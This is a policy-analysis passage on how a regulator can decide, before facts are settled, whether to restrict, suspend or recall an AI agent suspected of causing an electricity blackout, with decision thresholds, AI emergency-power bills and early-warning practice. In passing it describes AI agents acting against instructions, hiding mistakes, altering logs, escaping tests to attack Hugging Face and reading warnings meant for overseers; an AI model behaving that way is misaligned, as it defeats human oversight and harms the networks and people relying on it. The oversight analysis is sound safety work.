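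Agencies can also publish their disagreements. In January 2017, three US agencies judged that Russia had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election. They published their confidence levels, which were high for the CIA and the FBI and moderate for the NSA, so readers could see which claim they differed on.

After some months, the regulator in the electricity example might be able to write something like this:

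- There is about a 95% chance that commands from the agent's account opened the switches. Our confidence is high, because two other companies' records agree.
- There is about a 60% chance that the agent itself sent them, as opposed to a person using its account. Our confidence is low, because we have not seen the login records.
- We cannot yet estimate whether the agent knew that it was acting against its instructions. Nobody has been able to rerun the same version.

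A minister could act on the first statement without waiting for the other two.

### How precise the answer needs to be

An institution needs to identify the cause only as precisely as its decision requires. Suppose the regulator gives the remaining explanations these probabilities: 30% for an equipment fault, 25% for a mistake by the agent, 20% for a person misusing the agent, 15% for a person using the agent's account to frame it, and 10% for the agent acting against its instructions. If the regulator acted only on the most likely explanation, it would repair the equipment and leave the agent alone, despite a 70% chance that the harmful command came through the agent's account. Requiring a human to approve every switching command from that account would help in most of those cases, and the regulator could do this without knowing which one was true.

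The institution should group possible explanations by what would stop the harm from happening again. It will need to split some groups before making a permanent repair, because a fix that prevents a mistake may not stop a misaligned agent. Someone should also inspect the equipment, since a fault is still possible.

The FAA did not need to settle its dispute with L3Harris before taking temporary measures to protect its network, because both sides agreed that a new router had started the flood. Whether the technician or the router's design was at fault matters more for deciding who should pay and what to change permanently. A second new router, in Texas, also malfunctioned. An incompatibility would explain this better than one bad installation, unless the flood from Arkansas also caused the Texas malfunction.

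Assigning blame usually takes much more evidence. A court may have to decide who sent the command, whether they intended the harm, and how much difference the command made. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, describes a measure of a cause's responsibility for an outcome, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If the supply would have stayed on without the agent's command, k is 0 and the command's responsibility is 1. If a broken relay would have cut the supply a second later anyway, the relay would have to be fixed before the outcome depended on the command, so k is 1 and the responsibility is a half. This measure might help to divide the cost of the damage, but it doesn't measure intent, and nobody needs it to protect the other three networks.

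A temporary restriction can still look like a verdict, which is unfair to an innocent supplier and can divide the public over who was to blame. The regulator should name the explanations the restriction covers and say that it hasn't chosen between them.

In Sverdlovsk, some patients fell ill as late as six weeks after the spores escaped. An official who knew in the first week only that the spores had blown south from the laboratory could have concentrated antibiotics on the people in their path, and found out later about the missing filter and who was at fault.

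## Choosing what to do before the facts are known

The regulator in the electricity example may not find out for months, or ever, why the power failed. Meanwhile, it has to decide whether the agent can keep running in the other three networks. That decision depends on how likely the engineer is to be right, but also on what each measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### The action threshold

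Call the cost of a measure C, the loss from another failure L, and the share of that loss that the measure would avert e. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If the regulator does nothing, it should expect to lose pL on average. If it acts, it pays C whether or not the engineer is right, and it still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when peL is greater than C, which means when

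p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold.

Suppose that if the engineer is right, the failure will happen again in the other networks and cost $2 billion, including a money value for deaths and injuries. Suspending the agent for three days would cost $20 million, mostly to pay staff to do its work. It would prevent half of the loss, or $1 billion, because three days is enough time to protect against some repeats but not all. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the engineer is right is above a threshold of 2%, which is $20 million divided by $1 billion.

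At the prior of 1%, the suspension would save $10 million on average and cost $20 million, so the regulator should let the agent keep running. After the accusation, the probability is 2.9% and the average saving is $29 million, so the regulator should suspend it. Even if the engineer had a strong motive to blame the agent, the probability is 2.1% and the average saving is $21 million, so the suspension is still just worth its cost.

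The regulator can therefore think that the engineer is almost certainly wrong and still be right to act. Out of 34 accusations like this, about one would be true. Suspending the agent in all 34 cases would cost $680 million and prevent $1 billion in losses.

A recall, which means removing the agent from every network and replacing it, costs $600 million. If it averts the same half of the loss, its threshold is 60%. An account full of details that were hard to invent brought the probability to only 50.5%, so even that account would not justify a recall.

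The 2% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the failure will recur. If an agent that caused the failure had only an even chance of causing it again, the expected loss would halve and the threshold would double to 4%, so 2.9% would no longer be enough. The cost, C, should also include any danger that the suspension creates. If the staff are out of practice and have a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion blackout, that would add $20 million to the cost and also double the threshold.

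A measure should also be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose the recall would avert 80% of the loss. Its threshold would fall to 37.5%, so a probability of 50.5% would seem to justify it. But compared with suspending the agent, the recall costs another $580 million and averts another $600 million of loss if the engineer is right, so the regulator would have to be 97% sure of that before choosing the recall.

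### The value of checking

If the regulator knew for certain whether the agent was guilty, it would suspend only a guilty agent. With a 2.9% probability of guilt, that would save the $20 million cost of suspension about 97% of the time, so knowing would be worth about $19 million. The regulator should pay no more than that for an investigation whose only purpose is to decide on the suspension.

Certainty is worth less when the regulator's probability estimate is further from the threshold. At the prior of 1%, it would be worth about $10 million, since the regulator would otherwise do nothing and usually be right. At 50.5%, it would also be worth about $10 million, because the regulator would otherwise suspend the agent and be right about half the time. So officials whose estimate is far above the threshold for a cheap measure shouldn't delay it to gather more evidence, though they may need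 that evidence for a more expensive one.

Real checks are less reliable. The independent expert's sensor test would find the fault in 80% of guilty agents and 10% of innocent ones. If the regulator suspends the agent only when the fault appears, the test is worth about $12 million.

Waiting for the result can reduce or eliminate that benefit. Suppose the test takes a day, and suspending the agent a day later would avert 40% of the loss instead of 50%. The test is then worth about $7 million. If the delay cut that share to 25%, the test would be worth nothing, and the regulator would do just as well to suspend the agent immediately without testing.

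The regulator could also suspend the agent first and test it while it is off. If the cost builds up evenly, the suspension costs about $7 million a day, and the regulator can lift it as soon as a reliable test finds no problem.

### From copying logs to halting development

The regulator has a range of measures, and the more expensive ones are generally harder to undo:

| Measure | Can the regulator undo it? | Evidence it needs |
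|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Yes, completely | A serious failure at a site where an AI agent had control |
| Restrict the agent's permissions | Yes, within hours | A plausible way for the agent to have caused the failure |
| Suspend the agent | Within days, but nobody gets the lost work back | A probability above the threshold, and a reason to think other sites are in danger |
| Recall the agent | Only at great expense | Independent evidence that the agent was the cause, and that no cheaper fix would work |
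| Halt development of the model | Only partly, because staff leave and rivals move ahead | Evidence that the fault comes from the model or its training and would affect later systems |

The blackout and the wiped server justify preserving evidence even if nobody believes the engineer. Copies of the logs would be equally useful for clearing the supplier or implicating it.

Restricting permissions could mean that a person has to approve every switching command. Suppose this costs $4 million over three days and averts 40% of the loss. The threshold is then 0.5%, so the regulator could justify the restriction on the prior alone. Also suspending the agent would cost another $16 million and avert only another 10% of the loss, which is justified only if the probability is at least 8%. At 2.9%, the regulator should therefore choose the restriction alone. A network that has already let go of the staff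 who could approve the commands doesn't have this option, so the 2% threshold for suspension still applies there.

Cheap measures are attractive partly because people easily overestimate how much harm they avert. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, although its crew had followed some of the recommended steps. The instructions had a low cost (C), but their effectiveness (e) was much lower than the FAA had assumed.

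A halt to development would be pointless if badly set permissions on one network caused the catastrophe. But if training taught the model to hide its mistakes, removing one agent would leave every other product built on that model in use. An order that covered only released products might also miss the danger, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

### Keeping options open

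In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should count the loss of future choices against any irreversible step. Their example was building on a natural area. An owner who waits a year can still build, but building now can't be undone when the owner finds out what the area was worth.

Suppose the engineer's account is detailed enough to make the probability 50.5%. A recall that averts half the loss is justified only if the probability is at least 60%, so the regulator suspends the agent and has the expert test it. If the fault appears, the probability rises to 89%, and the regulator can order the recall if it would still avert half the loss. If the fault doesn't appear, the probability falls to 18%, and the regulator has avoided wasting $600 million on an immediate recall.

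Waiting can close off some options, although officials often treat it as the choice that keeps them all open. Logs may expire or the agent may alter them, and shutting the agent down later will not recover any credentials it has already stored elsewhere. Delay can also make a suspension more disruptive, because staff get less practice at running the switches every month that the network relies on its agent.

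When acting and waiting would both do permanent damage, the regulator has to compare how much each would do. Shutting down a hospital's supply to stop a suspect agent could kill people within hours, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any the agent might cause.

### Pascal's Mugging

The threshold falls as the possible loss rises, and an accuser can claim any loss they like. If the engineer said the agent was about to do $2 trillion of damage, the threshold for the three-day suspension would be 0.002%. A regulator could rarely be 99.998% sure that an accusation was false, so anyone willing to tell a big enough lie could dictate policy.

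Nick Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) is the best-known version of this objection. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something much more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and keeps raising the reward. Pascal hands over the wallet once the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability he gives to receiving it, comes to more than the wallet is worth.

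The most useful reply for a regulator is to set L itself rather than let the accuser choose it. It should base the $2 billion on what it knows about how many people the three networks supply and what a nine-hour failure costs them. If the engineer says $2 trillion, the regulator should ask how a failure of three electricity networks could cost that much, and keep its own figure unless it gets a good answer.

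Another reply is that bigger claims deserve lower probabilities. If a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely, the expected loss stays the same and the liar gains nothing by exaggerating. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for something like this, because very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. Liars also have more reason to tell big stories than small ones, so big claims are more likely to be invented. But the probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger loss. Studies of North American blackouts, for example, have found that large ones are rarer than small ones, but not by enough to make their expected loss negligible.

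Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should treat a chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. This would stop the mugger, but it would also let a regulator approve 1,000 separate agents that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, although the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 5%. Other philosophers would limit the badness assigned to any outcome. If the limit were low enough to defeat every mugger, a disaster that killed a billion people might count as hardly worse than one that killed a million.

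The supplier could reply, also without evidence, that suspending its agent would itself cause a $2 trillion collapse. Two unsupported claims like these roughly cancel out, so the regulator has to go back to the evidence for each.

None of these replies is needed at 2.9%, a probability that insurers and engineers deal with every day. A warning about human extinction is also not a mugging just because the stakes are enormous. Someone who rejects Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% should explain why it is too high, since an extinction risk of 10% would justify very expensive measures under almost any theory.

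### When people learn the rule

Once people knew that an accusation could get an agent suspended, competitors, dismissed employees and investors who had bet against the supplier would have a reason to make one. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who had lost money betting against the technology company Emulex, put out a fake press release reporting that its chief executive had resigned. Emulex briefly lost about $2 billion in market value before the exchange halted trading, and Jakob made about $240,000.

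Suppose false accusations become so common that the regulator thinks the next accuser has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would blame the agent 90% of the time. The accusation then raises the probability only from 1% to 1.3%. This is below the 2% threshold, so the regulator should ignore the accusation, even if this engineer is honest. The policy of suspending agents on one person's word was sound for the first accusation, but it stopped working because people learned about it.

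To keep the reports useful, the regulator can announce that it responds to details it can check. Even from this accuser, a detail that was very hard to invent would raise the probability to 20.8%. The regulator can also prosecute people who knowingly make false reports, as long as it protects those who are honestly mistaken. And it can begin with measures that would gain a liar little. A human-approval rule is still worthwhile at a probability of 1.3%, because its threshold is 0.5%, and it damages a rival's business much less than a suspension.

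During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the IRA usually gave a recognised codeword when it phoned in a bomb warning. Hoaxers were unlikely to know the codeword, so it helped the police tell IRA warnings from hoaxes and, in the model's terms, lowered the invention rate. But the codeword showed only who was calling. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a breakaway group, gave a codeword with misleading warnings about a bomb in Omagh. The police moved people away from the courthouse and towards the car that held the bomb, which killed 29 people. A regulator that has confirmed an accuser's identity and access still has to check the accuser's claim about where the danger is.

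### Precaution and the worst case

So far the regulator has compared average losses. Critics of this approach point out that nobody really knows the probabilities. Several rules don't need them, or need only a range. The following table gives the total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, using the version of the recall that averts 80% of the loss:

| | If the engineer is right | If the engineer is wrong |
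|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 0 |
| Suspend for three days | 1,020 | 20 |
| Recall | 1,000 | 600 |

Under maximin, the regulator picks the choice whose worst result is least bad, which here is the recall, at $1,000 million. The regulator would spend an extra $580 million if the engineer is wrong in order to save $20 million if the engineer is right. Because maximin ignores the probability, the regulator would make the same choice at 2.9%, 1% or one in a million.

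Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and selects the choice whose worst shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could turn out $1,000 million worse than the best choice, a recall $600 million worse, and a suspension at most $20 million worse, so the regulator would suspend the agent. Using expected value, the regulator would also suspend it at 2.9% but would do nothing at 1%. Under minimax regret, it would suspend the agent in both cases.

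In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. They would judge each choice by the probability in the range that is least favourable to it. If the engineer's account leaves the regulator with a range of 2% to 50%, the regulator would again suspend the agent. But it would also have suspended the agent before the accusation if it could say only that the probability was between 0.2% and 5%, because 5% is above the threshold. A liar could therefore exploit this rule without convincing anyone, just by making the regulator less sure of the probability.

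The precautionary principle comes in versions that give different advice. Governments agreed to a mild one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That fits the 2% threshold well, since the regulator acts without certainty but has checked that the measure is cost-effective. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists drew up in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on with the activity. Under it, the regulator would keep the agent switched off until its supplier proved it safe, which the supplier may never be able to do.

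The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. If the networks' staff might cause a blackout while the agent is off, nobody can prove that the suspension is safe either. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, which applies maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum, and the other options have unacceptable results.

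The electricity example doesn't meet those conditions, because $600 million matters and the regulator has at least a rough probability. A decision about whether to continue training a model that might escape human control could come closer. For ordinary incidents, the regulator should use expected value, then repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest probabilities it finds believable. If the decision doesn't change, the regulator doesn't need to settle which probability is right.

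### Who has to prove what

Legal standards of proof are also thresholds for action. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Most civil cases require a probability just over 50%, because courts treat a mistake in either direction as about equally bad.

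In the electricity example, suspending an innocent agent wastes $20 million, while failing to suspend a guilty one costs $980 million more than suspending it would have. The second mistake is 49 times as expensive as the first, so the threshold for suspension is again 2%. If the law required the regulator to show that the agent was probably guilty, it could not suspend the agent until the probability of guilt exceeded 50%, which is 25 times that threshold.

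Whether a regulator can act depends largely on what it has to prove. It may be unable to show that the agent probably caused the blackout but easily able to show that there is probably a 2% risk. US courts have accepted arguments based on risk. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol without requiring proof that exhaust fumes had already harmed people. It reasoned that a smaller probability can justify action when the possible harm is greater. Four years later, however, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the agency had not first shown a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one in a billion chance of cancer could not count as significant but that a one in a thousand chance might. A 2.9% chance of a $2 billion blackout is well above both figures.

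Congress is considering several ways to allocate the burden for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors of one, the SAFE AI Act, describe its emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

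A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from the version introduced in July, which the Canary Institute examines in its commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of these proposals is law.

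| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | A serious and immediate danger, or a new model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by refusing approval | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary, by a written order | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage |
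| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A system that can cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one of three causes |

The MONITOR Act puts most of the burden of proof on the developer. A model needs the regulator's approval before it can go on the market, so if nobody can find out whether it is safe, it stays off. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government carries the burden, so missing evidence helps the developer. This difference matters a great deal in a case like the electricity example, where someone has wiped the logs.

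Anthropic's draft would be especially hard to use there. The three causes it recognises are a bioweapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control. An agent that blacked out a city because it misread a sensor might not fit any of them, although it would be just as dangerous to the other networks. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department, as Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, the users and the public (C in the formula). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running (eL).

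A defender of the draft could answer that the court would have found an imminent catastrophic risk before it considered the costs. Another good argument for involving a judge is that the government can be a compromised source too, and an official with a political grudge could use a vague report to shut down a company. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But a court could guard against abuse just as well by reviewing a short order a day or two after it took effect, and the networks would have some protection in the meantime.

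The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to this. The Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 more, with a quick hearing, and would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. But those periods are long. At the daily cost in the electricity example, a 45-day suspension would cost $300 million, and if it averted only half of the loss, its threshold would be 30%. The threshold for a 90-day suspension would be 60%, the same as for the recall. The Secretary should be able to issue a three-day order on weak evidence but need much better evidence to extend it.

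*Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the July version gave the government no power to demand documents or compel testimony, a gap that matters more than the wording of the standard. If the government had to prove its case while the developer kept the evidence, the emergency power would be almost useless against an uncooperative company. It would be better to let the government get a short order on reasonable suspicion alone. The developer would then have to produce its records before the order expired or face a longer one.

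The SAFE AI Act would make its emergency orders available almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model before the bill's evaluators were in place inside AI companies, and might have to rely on accounts like the one at the start of this example.

### Fixing triggers in advance

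Words like "imminent" and "serious" leave officials to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI criticises both the SAFE AI Act and California's recommendation, also from November 2026, that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown, for this reason. It proposes that organisations write down in advance which observable events require which response, and who decides.

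The second 737 MAX crash is a good argument for agreeing in advance on what evidence is enough to act. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it a day later, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The regulators were responding to the same crash but had different ideas of how much evidence was enough. If they had agreed beforehand to ground any new model after two similar crashes within six months, until someone explained the crashes, they would not have had to argue about it while the aircraft were flying.

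Fixed triggers also protect officials from lobbying, and companies from officials who want to make an example of them. But people change their behaviour in response to these triggers. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then dropped it. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt, which made the halt more likely. An AI company could similarly learn to keep its incidents just below a reporting limit.

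A fixed list of triggers will also leave out events its drafters didn't foresee. Officials need some freedom to act on an event that fits none of them, but they should have to publish their reasons.

The best triggers are events that an accusation alone can't bring about. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" as including loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights. Neither requires proof that anyone was harmed. Under the July version, these incidents would trigger a report within 72 hours but not a restriction, and the report wouldn't oblige the Secretary to act.

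An electricity regulator could go further and write rules like these:

- If the power fails for more than an hour without explanation where an AI agent can operate the switches, every network that uses the agent copies its logs to a machine the agent can't reach.
- If the logs at the failed site are also missing, a person approves every switching command at the other sites for the next week.
- If an outside record or an independent test shows that the agent sent a command it should not have sent, the other networks suspend it for three days.
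- The regulator orders a recall only after a hearing, in which the supplier can see the evidence and answer it.

In the electricity example, the first two rules would apply before the engineer said anything, so the engineer couldn't trigger them by lying. A saboteur could still trigger the second rule by wiping a server, but that is a crime that leaves traces, and it is harder than phoning in an accusation. The regulator could suspend the agent before the third rule applied if the probability and costs justified it. It would have to record the figures it used so that a court or a later inquiry could check them.

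Each restriction should also end on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it on new evidence. Otherwise a temporary measure may last for years because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it. A different official from the one who issued the order should decide whether to renew it, because renewal could become a habit.

The networks should practise running without their agents before a suspension is needed. An operator that has never switched its agent off can only guess what a suspension would cost, and its guess may be too high. If a practice run showed that the staff could manage for three days at a cost of $5 million instead of $20 million, with no loss of safety, the threshold for suspension would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The regulator could then suspend the agent on its prior of 1%, without having to decide whether to believe the engineer.

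## Issuing an early warning

In the electricity example, the regulator could warn the three other networks today, based on one doubtful report, or wait for better evidence and risk warning them too late. A warning has an action threshold like any other measure, but the harm it could do depends mostly on who receives it. An email to three control rooms would do very little harm, while a public announcement could ruin an innocent supplier, cause a rush to buy generators and alert whoever wiped the log server.

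While the evidence is still weak, the regulator can therefore warn the people who can prevent harm. It can tell everyone else when the evidence is stronger, or when there is something useful for them to do. For example, hospitals on the three networks could test their generators.

Private warnings can look unfair. On 5 December 1988, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The US government passed this on to airlines and embassies, and the embassy in Moscow posted it for its staff, but nobody told ordinary passengers. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax and the timing a coincidence, but officials appeared to have protected government staff and not the public. US policy now forbids warning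 government staff of a threat without also warning members of the public who face it.

Private warnings also leak. If 60 people at the three networks read the email and each has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 45%. The regulator should have a public statement ready before it sends the private warning.

### How the World Health Organization handles rumours

The World Health Organization (WHO) has dealt with unofficial reports of disease for decades. Governments have a strong motive to hide outbreaks, because they can lose tourists and export markets if the news gets out. Until 2007 the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs outbreak reporting, relied on governments' own reports and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

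The revised regulations, which countries agreed in 2005, work like this:

1. WHO may use a report from anyone, including a newspaper, a doctor or a charity. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get the report verified.
2. The government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to pass on what it knows.
3. WHO offers to help investigate. If the government refuses, WHO may share its information with other governments when the danger is serious enough.

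Governments must also assess urgent events within 48 hours, and notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that one might be an international emergency. A government can delay this process but can't veto it.

WHO had started checking rumours systematically before it had these powers. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) reports the results from July 1997 to July 1999. The verification team put 246 outbreaks on a weekly list sent to about 800 subscribers, mostly health officials and aid organisations. It later failed to substantiate two of them. The team also followed up 69 reports that it left off the list. Of these, 58 did not qualify as outbreaks or did not matter internationally, four could not be substantiated and seven were never resolved. So the team failed to confirm at most 13 of the 315 events, or about 4%, although 71% of the first reports of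 the listed outbreaks came from unofficial sources.

The 96% figure applies only to the small share of reports that the team followed up, which it chose because they looked important, and not to rumours in general. The proportion was much lower during the bird flu outbreak of 2004, when WHO's Western Pacific office assigned an officer to search for rumours of one disease. *Rumor surveillance and avian influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues) found that nine out of 40 were true. An AI regulator should probably expect a proportion closer to this after a famous incident, when many people are looking for another one. Checking 40 rumours to find nine outbreaks is still a good use of an officer's time.

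In the 1990s, late reports delayed warnings more than verification did. The first report reached the team a median of 18 days after an outbreak began, and it took another three days for the event to appear on the list. WHO kept the list confidential and put only officially confirmed outbreaks on its public website. Some critics thought readers should judge the raw reports for themselves. Grein and colleagues replied that most health workers lacked the time and contacts to do so.

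Madoff and Brownstein write in *Rumors of Pandemic* that health authorities at every level now routinely monitor unofficial sources. Lorthe, Pollack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the EpiCore outbreak verification system*, describe one new way to check a report without going through a government, in which a network of volunteer health professionals uses its local knowledge to answer questions about unverified threats.

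The 24-hour deadline is hard to enforce. WHO picked up reports of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, and WHO told other governments and the public on 5 January. WHO could ask without an official notification, but it couldn't penalize a late answer. Countries amended the regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, but didn't give WHO a way to penalize delay.

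Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model a government's decision to report, including the effect of sanctions that other countries impose out of fear, before anyone confirms an outbreak. Such sanctions punish countries that may have nothing to report, but they also reduce the additional harm from admitting to an outbreak, because the country is already suffering part of it. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that false rumours do the most damage in poorer countries, which often can't investigate quickly enough to disprove them.

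### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI regulator could copy WHO's deadlines and its separate lists, but it would find verification much harder. Several laboratories can test samples from the same patient, and an outbreak usually sends patients to more than one hospital. The evidence of an AI incident may all be on one company's servers. A government asked about the incident may know nothing about it and have no legal power to make the company answer.

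WHO also knew a lot about the diseases on its list. Cholera accounted for 78 of the 246 outbreaks, and doctors have studied it for two centuries. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI agents black out cities, so the regulator's prior is much less reliable.

A third difference is that an AI agent, unlike cholera, might read the warning if its operator leaves the email in a mailbox the agent can search. An attacker looking for a method to copy might read it too. The regulator should send its notice through a channel that the agent can't reach. It should also send the notice quickly. The July agents got into Hugging Face within days of setting up their message board, so a warning with WHO's 18-day delay would have come too late.

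### False alarms

If the regulator warns the networks whenever an accusation makes it 2.9% likely that an agent caused a failure, about 33 in 34 of its warnings will be false alarms. Each warning may be worth sending, but people might eventually stop responding.

The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which have been false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm, they found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people where the false-alarm rate had been one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between areas). Longer notice reduced deaths by a similar amount, so the weather service could not save lives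 just by issuing more warnings or fewer.

Later surveys have had conflicting results. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But residents' own estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate and did not predict whether they took shelter. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people there would protect themselves, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to do so.

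Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, while the surveys asked people what they had done or would do, which they may misremember or exaggerate. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical comparison misses, such as how many people have somewhere safe to go. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado lands five miles away, a forecaster may call the warning correct while a resident calls it a false alarm, or the reverse. The effect probably exists in some places but not everywhere.

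If the regulator issues many warnings, even a small drop in the networks' response after a false alarm could matter. Suppose a warning gets the networks to have a person approve every switching command. At a probability of 2.9%, this saves about $19 million on average after its cost. If the regulator later issues ten similar warnings, and a false alarm makes the networks 1 percentage point less likely to respond to each, the loss is about $2 million, far less than the first warning saves. If it makes them 10 points less likely to respond, the loss is about $19 million, which cancels the saving.

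Warning fewer people at a time can reduce the risk that they learn to ignore warnings. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) relays an argument that residents of Joplin, Missouri, had learned to ignore sirens before a tornado killed about 160 people there in 2011. In many places, sirens sounded across a whole county when only a small part of it was in danger. Similarly, a regulator should warn the networks that use this agent rather than every network that uses AI.

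The regulator could also raise its threshold for issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have done this and miss more tornadoes as a result. Simmons sees merit in the change. But a missed AI failure might spread to other networks, so the regulator should be slower to raise its threshold for warnings that call only for precautions that are easy to take.

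### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics often say that AI safety advocates have lost their credibility. The journalist Kevin Roose has argued that people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe follows. A common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, and nothing terrible happened.

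The advocates reply that they rarely predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. OpenAI, for example, delayed a release to study the risk of spam and fake news, which is different from predicting a disaster. This answers most of the examples well, but some advocates did ask for too much too early. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls for models that took more than 10²³ calculations to train, when Meta had already released a model above that threshold to the public. People understandably remember proposals like this as failed predictions, although they weren't predictions.

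How much a decade without a catastrophe should count against a forecaster depends on what they forecast. Suppose someone initially thinks that a 10% estimate of extinction within ten years is as likely to be right as an estimate of 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the probability that the 10% estimate was right falls only to 47%. If the forecaster had said 90% instead, the probability that they were right would fall to 9%. The charge of crying wolf is therefore weak against estimates like Evan Hubinger's, though it is strong against confident predictions with near dates.

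A warning can't earn trust if a quiet period could never count against it. Advocates would be easier to assess if they also made forecasts about the next year, and people should judge each forecaster by their own record. The attack on Hugging Face supported those who had warned that agents would break out of tests, but it is only weak evidence about extinction.

Sometimes a predicted disaster doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored years as two digits, and 1 January 2000 passed with few failures. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. The best way to check whether a warning prevented harm is to look at what happened to those who ignored it. Some countries did much less work on the date problem than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the spending on fixes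 was unnecessary.

### Stating uncertainty

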